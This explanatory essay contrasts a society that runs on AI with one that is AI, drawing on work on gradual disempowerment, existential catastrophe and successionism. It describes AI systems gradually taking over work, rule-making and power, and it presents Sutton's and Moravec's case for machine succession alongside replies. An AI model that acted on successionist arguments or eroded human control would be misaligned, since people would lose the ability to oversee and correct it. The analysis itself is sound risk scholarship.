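# A civilisation that runs on AI and a civilisation that is AI: the difference, and why replacing humans is judged a catastrophe

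## What it means for a civilisation to run on AI, or to be AI

A civilisation that runs on AI is a society in which AI does much or most of the work, while people set the aims and can change or stop what the machines do. A civilisation that is AI is a society in which AI systems do the work, make the decisions and set the aims, whether or not humans still live in it. The two differ in who has authority over the machines and what the work is for. They could still look alike from the outside for a long time, since both might have full shops, punctual trains and rich people.

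Many people who study the risks of AI would consider a slide from a civilisation that runs on AI to one that is AI a catastrophe comparable to human extinction, though some thinkers would welcome it. The contrast has no known single author, but others have used similar wording. Joschka Fischer, a former German foreign minister, wrote in *Is AI a Master or Slave?* (Project Syndicate, 2023) that the development from a human civilisation into a machine one might end by removing humans altogether.

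Two existing pictures of the future fit a society that runs on AI. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram assigns the goals to humans and the execution to machines. He argues that a box that thinks as well as a brain would still lack human purposes, because those come from a particular biology, psychology and cultural history. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* focuses instead on control, which people and organisations keep, while a growing share of human jobs consists of controlling AI. These conditions are not quite the same, because people could go on supplying goals, in the form of vague wishes, after they had lost any say in how the machines interpreted them.

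### Terms

Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, describes an AI agent as a system that can reason, remember, plan and act autonomously. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more usable definition by distinguishing an agent from a system that answers a question and stops. An agent chooses the intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at every stage. They treat this autonomy as a matter of how people deploy a system and do not imply that the system is conscious, so the same model can be an agent in one office and a reference tool in another.

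Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a slightly stricter definition in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, where he requires it to be better than the best human at *every* mental task. AI Snake Oil calls the idea, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. The contrast between running on AI and being AI does not depend on whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Systems well short of superintelligence can be hard to control if enough important decisions pass through them.

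Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, whether that system is software, a government or an economy. The paper is about how people might lose influence as AI replaces human work in many small steps.

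Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which institutions stay aligned with human interests. Explicit control is people's influence through formal means such as votes, laws, ownership and purchases. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, consent or taxes. For example, a government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to pay for schools even if no voter asks for them. They think people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

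### Four questions

Four questions help to place a society between the two conditions. They are a working device for the present discussion, not an established test.

1. Who does the work?
2. Who can change the rules?
3. Whose ends does the work serve?
4. What would stop if the humans disappeared, and what would stop if the AI did?

The question about rules concerns practical ability, not whether people watch every transaction or understand every component. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki hold that people have meaningful agency if they can use suitable institutions to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

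A civilisation may end up serving nobody's purposes, because human purposes can drop out without a rival set replacing them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems that follow their instructions but still drift away from human interests, because they pursue measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people.

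Asking what would happen if either the machines or the people disappeared shows how much each depends on the other. Both directions matter because a society can be unable to function without its machines even though the machines' work would be pointless or impossible without the people.

### A tax office in four stages

Consider a national tax office that takes on more AI over the years.

| Stage | Who does the work? | Who can change the rules? | Whose ends does it serve? | What stops without humans? | What stops without AI? |
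|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software drafts assessments, officials sign them | Software and officials together | Parliament; officials can reject a draft | The public's, so far as parliament represents it | Everything, since nobody signs and nobody pays | Very little, though work slows |
| 2. AI assesses, officials hear appeals | AI, except in disputes | Parliament; officials can overturn an assessment | The public's, with fewer human corrections on the way | Appeals at once, revenue soon after | Assessment, until the office has trained people again |
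| 3. AI also decides appeals and drafts rules that parliament passes | AI, almost throughout | Parliament in law; in practice only if it can judge the drafts | The public's if the drafts match what voters want, otherwise whatever target the system optimises | New rules, and revenue, since people still pay most of the tax | Assessment, appeals and drafting, perhaps for years |
| 4. AI-run firms pay most of the tax, AI adopts the rules, people receive transfers | AI, in the office and in the economy | AI systems | People's only while the rules happen to provide for them | The transfers | Nearly everything, including people's income |

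The answers for the office where officials sign drafts are less reassuring than they look, because an official with several hundred drafts to sign before the evening may be signing without judging. KunYuan, the founder of a small AI research company in Singapore, describes "human-in-the-loop" decaying into "human-at-the-end" in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. By the time the person clicks to confirm, KunYuan writes, the machine has already defined the problem, screened the evidence, ranked the options and supplied the reasons. The essay includes no measurements, so it cannot show how common this is. The office is still easy to repair at this point, because its officials know how to assess a return by hand and could soon go back to doing so.

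Once AI does the assessing, the tax office depends on the technology far more. If the software failed in the filing season, the treasury would run short, and the office would no longer have enough staff to take over. But authority mostly stays where it was. Parliament can change the rates, a taxpayer can get a human being to overturn a wrong assessment, and the minister can buy a different system. In a civilisation that runs on AI, people depend on the technology but largely keep authority over it, much as they depend on the electricity grid without supposing that it governs them.

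The office where AI also decides appeals and drafts the rules is harder to classify. Every rule still goes through parliament, but Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who nominally decide while relying on AI for what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is. 80,000 Hours describes a similar case in business, where a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and the share price plummets because the AI had the far better strategy. The board still has the formal power to decide, but overruling the AI does the company too much damage.

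Whether parliament is in that position depends on facts missing from the table, such as whether it employs its own tax lawyers and whether the office has ever rehearsed working without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines while intervention grows harder because it has no workable alternative. They add that intervention is easier with independent fallback systems, deliberately retained human expertise and tested procedures for the changeover. An office with all of these still runs on AI, but if it lets them lapse, it is probably on its way to becoming something else, even if its statutes stay the same.

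At that point the government still depends on people for one thing, its revenue, because they earn most of the income. That dependence ends when AI-run firms pay most of the tax. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income more than on taxes and is less responsive to its citizens. Transfers then reverse the old relation by giving the state economic leverage over the people it pays. These people need not be poor. The same paper distinguishes *relative* disempowerment, in which people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The tax office in its final form could exist under either, and the people who receive the transfers cannot choose between them.

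Dependence on AI and loss of human authority can each occur without the other, although they rise together across the table as a whole. The office where AI assesses and people keep control of the rules depends heavily on AI, but people there keep their authority. People can also give up authority without becoming dependent. Suppose parliament gives an AI system sole and irrevocable power to set a single tax rate, using a formula that a clerk could work out with a pencil. Nobody technically needs the system, and if it broke, collection would continue the next morning, but people have still given up their authority over that rate.

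### Extinction, disempowerment and replacement

People discussing AI risk often confuse three outcomes. Extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Disempowerment means people lose effective influence over the direction of their society, which can happen while they live and prosper. Replacement means AI takes over the roles people fill, up to the point where no role depends on a human.

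An asteroid could wipe out humanity without any AI being involved, and people would have run their own affairs until the end. Because the dead have no influence either, Sienicki and Sienicki treat the disempowerment of *surviving* humans as the distinct case. Disempowerment can also happen without extinction. For example, people might still farm, teach and nurse, and nothing would work without them, but a handful of AI systems might control electricity and payments and cut off any town whose council disobeyed them. Humans would no longer direct the society, even though they still filled nearly every role in it.

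Replacement can occur without the other two. A society could automate every paid job while its citizens keep an assembly that sets the aims, audits the systems and can change them at will. But if AI also fills the roles of voter, legislator and owner, and people have no way to take those roles back, they are disempowered as well as replaced. A merger of people with machines would make all three terms harder to apply.

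People might also choose some combinations of these outcomes. 80,000 Hours accepts that humanity may one day be happy to cede the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. An existential catastrophe is a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as one only on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

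How bad disempowerment is depends a great deal on whether it lasts. For permanent disempowerment Sienicki and Sienicki require two things: humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and it has also lost every realistic means of restoring that influence. Delegation alone does not qualify, nor does dependence, nor an interruption of control that people can end. They keep the two parts separate in their notation. The first quantity,

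*H*<sub>agency</sub>(*t*), between 0 and 1,

stands for how much effective influence people have at time *t*, with 0 for none and 1 for strong influence. The second,

*Q*<sub>agency</sub> = P(not *E*<sub>agency</sub> | *F*),

is the probability that people avoid the permanent loss of agency, *E*<sub>agency</sub>, given some hazardous process *F* in which AI plays a part. *H* describes the present and *Q* the prospects. A country halfway through a botched automation programme might have a low *H* for a few years and a high *Q*, because it still has the people and the institutions to undo the damage. A contented and well-run country might have a fairly high *H* while its *Q* falls, as the last officials who could run the tax office without AI retire.

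Nobody can yet quantify either. Sienicki and Sienicki call *H* a conceptual shorthand without a calibrated scale, and they don't specify how influence is distributed among people, so it is unclear how to score a world in which a dozen humans command all the AI. They also add irreversible civilisational collapse as an endpoint, alongside extinction and disempowerment. The endpoints can overlap and share causes, so multiplying the chances of avoiding each one does not generally give the chance of avoiding them all.

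The fact that people have not regained influence by a certain date does not prove that they never will. To show that the loss is permanent, one has to explain what prevents them from regaining it. By this standard, the tax office whose rules parliament still passes has not reached the endpoint, provided that the country could train tax lawyers again and find the time to use them. Even the office where AI adopts the rules has not reached it if people could still take that power away and enforce their decision.

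### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Every society that uses AI lets it make some decisions. In *Being Against Handoverism*, an essay on plans to let AI take charge, the blogger thezvi considers it obvious that some decision-making power will go to AI systems, and cites his own session with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. If a coding agent already holds a little authority, the difference between running on AI and being AI looks like one of degree.

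The objection is correct about the middle of the range. The tax office has no date on which it crossed over, and Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal threshold for lost agency. But the objection assumes a single scale, and the answers to the four questions do not all change together. A society can hand all its work to AI without changing who has the power to change the rules. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, relies on the same distinction in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, where he denies that automating tasks amounts to AI "running the world".

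Gradual change can also become irreversible, so that small steps lead to a different kind of situation. As the tax office loses its experienced assessors one at a time, one of those departures ends its ability to train successors, though probably nobody could say at the time which one. The objection still has some force, because how realistic it is to restore human control is a matter of degree. Restoration is realistic if it would cost a month's revenue and unrealistic if it would cause a famine, but many cases lie in between.

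### States and corporations

States and corporations already outlive their members, pursue goals that no single member chose, and affect people who can do little about it. On one view, humans have therefore lived inside non-human systems for centuries, and AI changes only how those systems operate.

The usual reply is that humans still staff those systems. According to Kulveit and colleagues, officials apply the law with discretion, and soldiers and police can question or refuse orders. If a government does too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its security services. The state also depends on the cooperation of taxpayers, most of whom comply without constant coercion.

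A cruel tax law today needs thousands of assessors, judges and bailiffs to carry it out, and some of them will stall or leak the plans. When AI both adopts and applies the rules, the same law takes effect without anyone having to be persuaded to enforce it.

The reply does not show that existing institutions serve people well. Human staff have carried out confiscations and genocides. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that reliance on people left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs. People can live under such a system for a long time before it falls. Rentier states also weaken the reply. Humans staff them at every level, yet they answer less to the general public because oil revenue lets them buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government may need to keep only a fairly small number of people content. And a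 human official protects the public only by exercising judgement, so one who confirms whatever the software proposes provides no protection.

It is also uncertain how long the reply will remain true. A ministry or a company can replace its staff with AI post by post while its name, charter and legal powers stay the same. Rulers have a motive to do this, because AI systems they can control do not build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Woodhouse that if AI becomes capable enough, there will be nothing left that only humans can do. Governments and companies would then no longer need to employ people, though they still could.

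## Arguments that replacing humanity would be a catastrophe

Suppose governments and companies stop needing people, and AI systems fill every role in society. Those who expect this to be a catastrophe disagree about why. Some think the AI systems would feel nothing, and others think they would have the wrong goals. Others are more concerned about the people alive at the time, the end of humanity as such, or losing the chance to reverse a mistake. A person can accept any one of these five arguments and reject the rest.

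### Lost experience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), imagines a society with enormous wealth and technology but no beings whose welfare matters. He writes that it would, in a sense, be uninhabited. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a society "a Disneyland with no children".

Bostrom's first premise is that wealth and technical ability are good only if they benefit someone who can feel. People generally assume that a company or a state has no experiences beyond those of its members, so they value it for what it does for people and dissolve it without guilt when it benefits no one. They also see nothing wrong with deleting software, or with a surgeon removing a diseased part of a brain so that the rest works better. Bostrom thinks most people would care about an alien kind of mind only if they believed it could have conscious experiences.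 He sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, so he would not count a world of conscious machines whose lives went well as this kind of catastrophe.

The second premise is that competition could eliminate conscious minds. Bostrom's story begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology that transfers a mind from a brain to a computer. Uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single mental abilities, or modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module and gives up its own ability to do arithmetic. Later it rents a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads who prefer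 to do these things themselves are less efficient than their rivals and lose out over time. The result is a collection of specialised modules that does the work extremely well but may contain no conscious mind. The story does not depend much on uploading, since firms that hand their tasks to AI one at a time face similar pressure.

Bostrom considers evolution's record of producing consciousness and then richer minds weak evidence that the trend will continue. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress. He also thinks present human life is out of balance with selection for reproduction. Couples have fewer children than they could support, which helps explain why economies have grown faster than populations and incomes have risen. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost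 instantly, and their numbers might double in days. Without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little for anything that did not raise output.

Bostrom also doubts that art and play might survive as a form of display, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information as a display, using fewer resources. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying wealth in public.

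Bostrom also does not expect the market to protect conscious minds. Everyone might want such minds to exist in the far future, but each person would spend their money on something else because their own contribution would make a negligible difference. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, but it would fall behind rivals that did not. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to the loss of conscious minds by default, only a global authority, or something that works like one, could prevent it.

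Bostrom does not claim that competition leads to a world without conscious experience, only that nobody has strong grounds for confidence either way. The weak point in his argument is the step from efficiency to the absence of experience. He gives good reasons to think competition would not reward consciousness for its own sake, but the most productive minds might still be conscious, because consciousness might come with the ability to plan or to combine many kinds of information. He concedes that the most efficient arrangement might group abilities into units roughly equivalent to a human mind. The comparison with companies doesn't settle the question, since it relies on the common assumption that companies aren't conscious, which nobody has a way to test. The argument therefore establishes a risk of unknown size.

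### Lost values

A conscious machine could still pursue things that no human would consider worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals and metamorals in detail. "Metamorals" is his term for, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

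Yudkowsky supports this with imaginary minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but does not value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he does not know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

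The difference between adding and multiplying helps explain the claim, although Yudkowsky does not put it this way. Suppose a future scores 10 out of 10 for novelty, for real achievement and for conscious enjoyment. Losing novelty reduces the future's total value from 30 to 20 if the scores are added, but from 1,000 to 0 if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky thinks that at least a few human values, though not all, behave like factors in a product.

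Yudkowsky also needs to show that machines would not develop human values on their own. An intelligent system has to try new things or it will miss better options, but it can do this without ever getting bored. For example, a visitor spending a month in a strange town could try several restaurants in the first week and then eat at the best one every night. A human would get tired of it, but a system that only maximises a score would have no reason to stop. He expects most possible goal-driven systems to behave this way.

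He responds similarly to the hope that a superintelligent machine would notice its goal was worthless and change it. To judge a goal worthless, a mind needs a standard, and it would use the standard it already has. The usual example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. It chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and learning that humans find paperclips pointless does not change which action that is.

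Some readers find this parochial. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and that this is what the future looks like if things go right. The wish for variety and strangeness is itself a human value. If no mind with that wish influences the future, nothing will work to bring such a galaxy about.

The essay is more persuasive about the possibility of a worthless future than about its likelihood. Yudkowsky says that he is stating a conclusion and that most of the supporting argument is in his earlier posts. His cases also involve one mind that pushes the whole future towards one goal. If many systems with different goals had to bargain, the loss of one value from one of them might do much less damage. Humans also disagree with each other, and if small differences in values were enough to ruin a future, one person's ideal world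 could be nearly worthless to another. His argument therefore depends on human values being much closer to each other than to a machine's.

The essay also predates AI systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing. The goals of such systems may start much closer to human values than a goal picked at random would. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because a system can describe human values very accurately and still pursue something else.

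### The wrong to people alive at the time

Replacement might also wrong the people it displaced, by killing them or by taking their property and power without their agreement. This argument assumes only that people have a claim not to be killed or robbed, and that they are entitled to a say in changes that would end their control over their own lives. It does not depend on a theory of consciousness or a view about distant galaxies.

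Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking human extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She assesses them using contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only the last two reasons pass this test. The first fails because people who never exist cannot object to anything, and the second because civilisation is not a person with complaints of its own.

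Humans could be dispossessed without violence. Bostrom mentions a coup, but also a slower kind of robbery in which powerful non-human agents influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. The victims might remain fairly rich but would still have lost something they were entitled to. Similarly, a family is wronged when a council gives its house to a stranger who will make better use of it, even if the council pays for the family to live in a comfortable flat.

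Consent to replacing humanity would be hard to establish. A firm that buys an AI system agrees to that purchase, and a voter who supports automated tax assessment agrees to that reform, but neither has agreed to the combined result of millions of similar choices. A referendum on the whole change would be better evidence of consent, but the majority would still be giving away something that also belonged to the minority and to children too young to vote.

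The argument from harm to living people is weakest against a slow and voluntary replacement. People might live long and pleasant lives among capable machines and freely choose to have few children, until the last human dies peacefully in old age some centuries later. Nobody would have killed or robbed anyone. If this would still be a catastrophe, the reason must be something other than harm to the living. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* makes a related point about sudden extinction. Even if humanity carries on, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, and the main difference seems to be that others will survive them.

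In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, from "further-loss views", on which something more is lost when nobody is left. Someone troubled by a peaceful extinction probably holds a further-loss view, and has to say what the further loss is.

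### The worth of humanity's continuation

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, examines that loss through how people value things now. He uses "the afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other human beings after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be horrified and would lose interest in many of their projects, even though the disaster would not shorten their own lives.

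Part of that horror might be concern for friends and relatives who would die in the collision. So Scheffler adds a second case, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. If people would still despair, their despair must have something to do with the absence of future people, who would have been strangers to nearly everyone now alive.

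Scheffler infers from these cases that much of what people value depends on an assumption that humanity will go on. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, gives research in science, technology and medicine as examples of what he thinks people would stop valuing without that assumption. Cholbi (2015) quotes Scheffler's explanation of what it means for things to matter less: people would see less reason to engage with them, be less emotionally invested in them and be less convinced of their worth. Scheffler also argues, in a passage reproduced in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that in this sense the survival of humanity matters more to people than their own. He does not deny that people are terrified of death, but claims that the imminent end of the species would do more than the prospect of their own deaths to stop them leading lives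 they find worthwhile.

Both of Scheffler's cases leave the world with no successors, whereas replacement would leave machines. A physicist might be content for an AI system to finish her theory, but a doctor looking for a cure for a human disease would have no future patients, however good the machines were at medicine. People who keep up a language, a religion or a family farm usually want other people to take it over. Scheffler's argument therefore applies more strongly to projects that need human successors than to those that need only competent ones.

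Scheffler's argument also relies on a guess about how people would react, which he supports with imagined cases rather than experiments. Some activities, such as listening to music or relieving a friend's pain, seem to remain worthwhile even if nobody comes afterwards. As Handfield notes in a paper on how the species should end, people already know that *Homo sapiens* will not exist forever. That knowledge does not seem to stop many of them from caring about their work. Scheffler needs to explain why an end in the next century would undermine their values when an end in the remote future does not.

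Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), offers a reason that depends less on how people would feel. He compares two grounds for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that survival increases the number of happy lives ever lived. The second is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake.

The choice between these grounds strongly affects how replacement is judged. If the aim is more happy lives, replacement could look like an improvement, because conscious machines might supply more of them than humans could. Frick's second ground avoids this result. Valuing a thing for its own sake often means cherishing and protecting it, and people can do that without wanting more things of the same kind, as when they want the Great Sphinx of Giza to survive but don't want another sphinx.

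Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, tests this idea with the example of the Sphinx, but she thinks a forest is a better comparison. Trees die, so anyone who wants to keep a forest has to let new ones grow. Wanting to keep humanity likewise means accepting that some new humans must exist. This is compatible with Frick's view as long as humanity itself has final value, and not merely the individual humans in it.

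Frick's account of what makes humanity special, as Finneron-Burns quotes it, includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to produce and appreciate art and science, and a sense of history. A machine society could conceivably have all of these. Frick also imagines humans who live in separate generations, each starting with no knowledge of the one before, and he judges that much of what we mean by humanity would be gone. By that standard, machines that preserved human libraries and continued human arguments might have a better claim to carry on humanity than those humans would. This is the most serious difficulty for the argument from humanity's worth, because the more that worth depends on abilities, the more easily machines could inherit it.

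Finneron-Burns answers by including human bodies in the definition of humanity. She defines it as human beings with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines replace them, even if the machines can do everything humans can. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that which species writes music may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. Advocates of machine succession regard this preference as speciesism, an unjustified bias towards one's own species.

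Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, in this case the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species. Partial reasons, such as a parent's reasons for favouring their own child, are still real reasons. They could justify people in refusing to be replaced, but they would not give an impartial observer grounds to think the universe had lost anything.

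### Irreversibility

People probably could not undo a full replacement of humanity, which makes being wrong about any of this more serious. One reason, which Yudkowsky gives in his essay, is that once the values that make a future worthwhile have disappeared, no one is left who wants to restore them. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether future AI systems will have experiences, whether their goals will be good, or how much human survival matters in itself. By waiting, people can keep studying these questions and still replace themselves later if the answers favour it.

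A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how strong the argument can be. Let *p* be the probability that replacement would turn out well, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it does not, with 0 standing for life under human control. Replacing humanity at once has an expected value of

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Now suppose that people wait, find out the truth and go ahead only if replacement would be good. If the delay costs *c*, waiting has an expected value of

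*pG* − *c*.

Waiting is better whenever the expected loss from acting at once, (1 − *p*)*L*, is greater than the loss from delay, *c*. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that replacement would be good, the gain if it is good (*G*) and the loss if it is bad (*L*) are both 100, and delay loses 5. Acting at once is then worth 90 − 10 = 80, and waiting is worth 90 − 5 = 85. Even a fairly confident supporter of machine succession would therefore have reason to wait.

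The calculation assumes that waiting brings knowledge. If people never found out whether machines are conscious, they would bear the losses from delay and learn nothing. Delay also carries irreversible risks, because a war or a pandemic could destroy humanity before it had created any successors, and humans might entrench bad values as permanently as machines could. So the argument gives more support to arrangements that allow experiments while keeping the power to stop them, and does not support a permanent ban on succession. Such arrangements are close to what it means for a civilisation to run on AI.

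Permanence is also central to the standard definition of an existential catastrophe. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes Bostrom's 2002 version, which covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm extends beyond the people alive at the time to every generation that could have followed.

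A thriving machine society does not meet the first half of this definition, because the machines are intelligent life that originated on Earth, but it can still meet the second half. Bostrom counts his uninhabited society as an existential disaster even though it has more wealth and technical ability than any society today, so by "potential" he must mean the potential for something worth having, not ability alone. If a machine economy permanently excludes that potential, it is a catastrophe by his definition, however fast it grows.

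Under other definitions of humanity, the same society would not be a catastrophe. In a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns discusses, Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life from Earth and says that a change which took people outside the biological species might be very desirable. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of humanity. Even if all three agreed on every fact about the machines, including that they were conscious and lived well, Bostrom and Ord could say that humanity had continued in another form, while Finneron-Burns would say that it had ended. She considers a future of intelligent life without humans no better than human extinction.

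### Which arguments still apply if things go well

The table records a judgement on whether each argument for calling replacement a catastrophe would still apply under each of three hopeful suppositions. Each supposition is assumed true in turn, with the other two left open.

| Argument | If the AIs are conscious | If the AIs hold good values | If humans live on in comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost experience | No | No | In part |
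| Lost values | Yes | No | In part |
| Wrong to people alive at the time | Yes | In part | In part |
| Worth of humanity's continuation | Disputed | In part | In part |
| Irreversibility | Yes | In part | Yes |

If the machines were conscious, someone would be there to benefit, but their lives might still not be worth living. Bostrom describes a second scenario in which the workers are conscious but do only drab, repetitive labour, because humour, friendship, sport and parenting no longer bring any advantage. The second argument still applies because values are lost in that world. Killing people would also be just as wrong if the killer could feel. The entry for humanity's worth is disputed because Ord would count conscious moral agents as part of humanity and Finneron-Burns would not.

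Giving machines good values would answer more of the arguments than making them conscious would. Even if such machines could not feel anything themselves, they would care whether anyone could, and would ensure that beings with experiences existed and did well. They would not murder or rob people, but they might still govern without permission, so the objection on behalf of living people would partly remain. Whether benevolent rule would be acceptable is a separate dispute. If humanity has final value, the machines would presumably try to preserve it, but they could not do so if people freely chose to have no children. The argument from irreversibility would also partly remain. Machines with good values could correct many of their own mistakes, but people would have to decide about replacement before they could be sure that the machines had such values.

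Replacing humanity could be a catastrophe even if the remaining humans lived comfortably. Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which conscious beings could lose to more efficient competitors. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and wealth shrinks. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. A comfortable human population would preserve some experience and some human values, but possibly only a very small part of what the future could have contained.

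Comfort might not preserve humanity in the fuller sense either. Finneron-Burns describes a case in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence and can no longer produce art or science. She judges that humanity does not survive in this case, even though the species does. Frick also thinks humanity's value gives people a reason to keep it flourishing and not merely alive. Comfortable people who still wrote, argued and raised children would be in a much better position, which is why the entry is "in part". But they would still have lost power they never agreed to give up, and comfort alone would not enable them to take it back.

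## Arguments that machines may rightly succeed humanity, and the replies

Successionists hold that AI can take humanity's place as the main bearer of civilisation, and that this can be good even if humans die out. The more careful among them defend this only if the machines think, feel and create at least as well as people do, and they see no tragedy in such machines inheriting the Earth.

### Machines as descendants

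The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicts a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it. He compares the machines of his day to newborns that need constant care, but expects them to be as complex as people within a century and later to go beyond anything people know. He argues that culture evolves too, and that inventions since the printing press have sped it up. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Moravec as not very alarmed by this because he considers the machines "ourselves in more potent form". Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism is false and dangerous.

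Moravec does not expect humans to suffer. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he says his later book, *Robot*, suggests how people could live comfortably in a fully automated economy.

The comparison with children explains why someone might be calm about machines replacing humanity, since parents expect their children to outlive them and do not feel robbed. But parents die whether or not they have children, while humanity has no fixed lifespan and could otherwise continue.

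Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped to found modern reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and error), adds a claim about inevitability. He set it out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation has a dominant, unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
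4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable, and he thinks people should be proud of it. He argues that stars came from dust, planets from stars and life from planets, and that life is now producing things it designs. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand something can deliberately change it. The abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI* calls for people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". At a conference reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it.

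The four-step argument that succession is inevitable is weaker than it looks. States that disagree about how to run the world still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And the most intelligent humans do not usually hold the most power. Physicists built the atomic bomb, for example, but politicians decided what to do with it. Sutton could reply that the gap between superintelligence and people will be far larger than the gap between physicists and politicians. That may be true, but the step from intelligence to power then rests on a guess about a situation nobody has observed. Even if all four steps are correct, they establish only that succession will happen, not that it would be good.

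Patel accepts the four steps but objects to the pride. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel answers that kinship would be a weak reason to hand over power, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who foresaw a generation of them would hesitate to give them power. Sutton replies that humanity's record is poor and that most people have little influence over events anyway, so he is open to change. Patel responds that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

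By the end of the interview Sutton agrees that people should seek voluntary change and not have it imposed on them. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, that the most intelligent things gain power whatever anyone wants, because succession is not inevitable if it needs people's consent.

A more modest version of the family argument starts from Scheffler's claim that people's lives have meaning partly because others will live after them. According to its abstract, *Why we should create artificial offspring* (2017) argues that artificial beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could fill that role, possibly better than biological children could. Such beings would not help with projects that need human successors.

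### Better lives in place of worse ones

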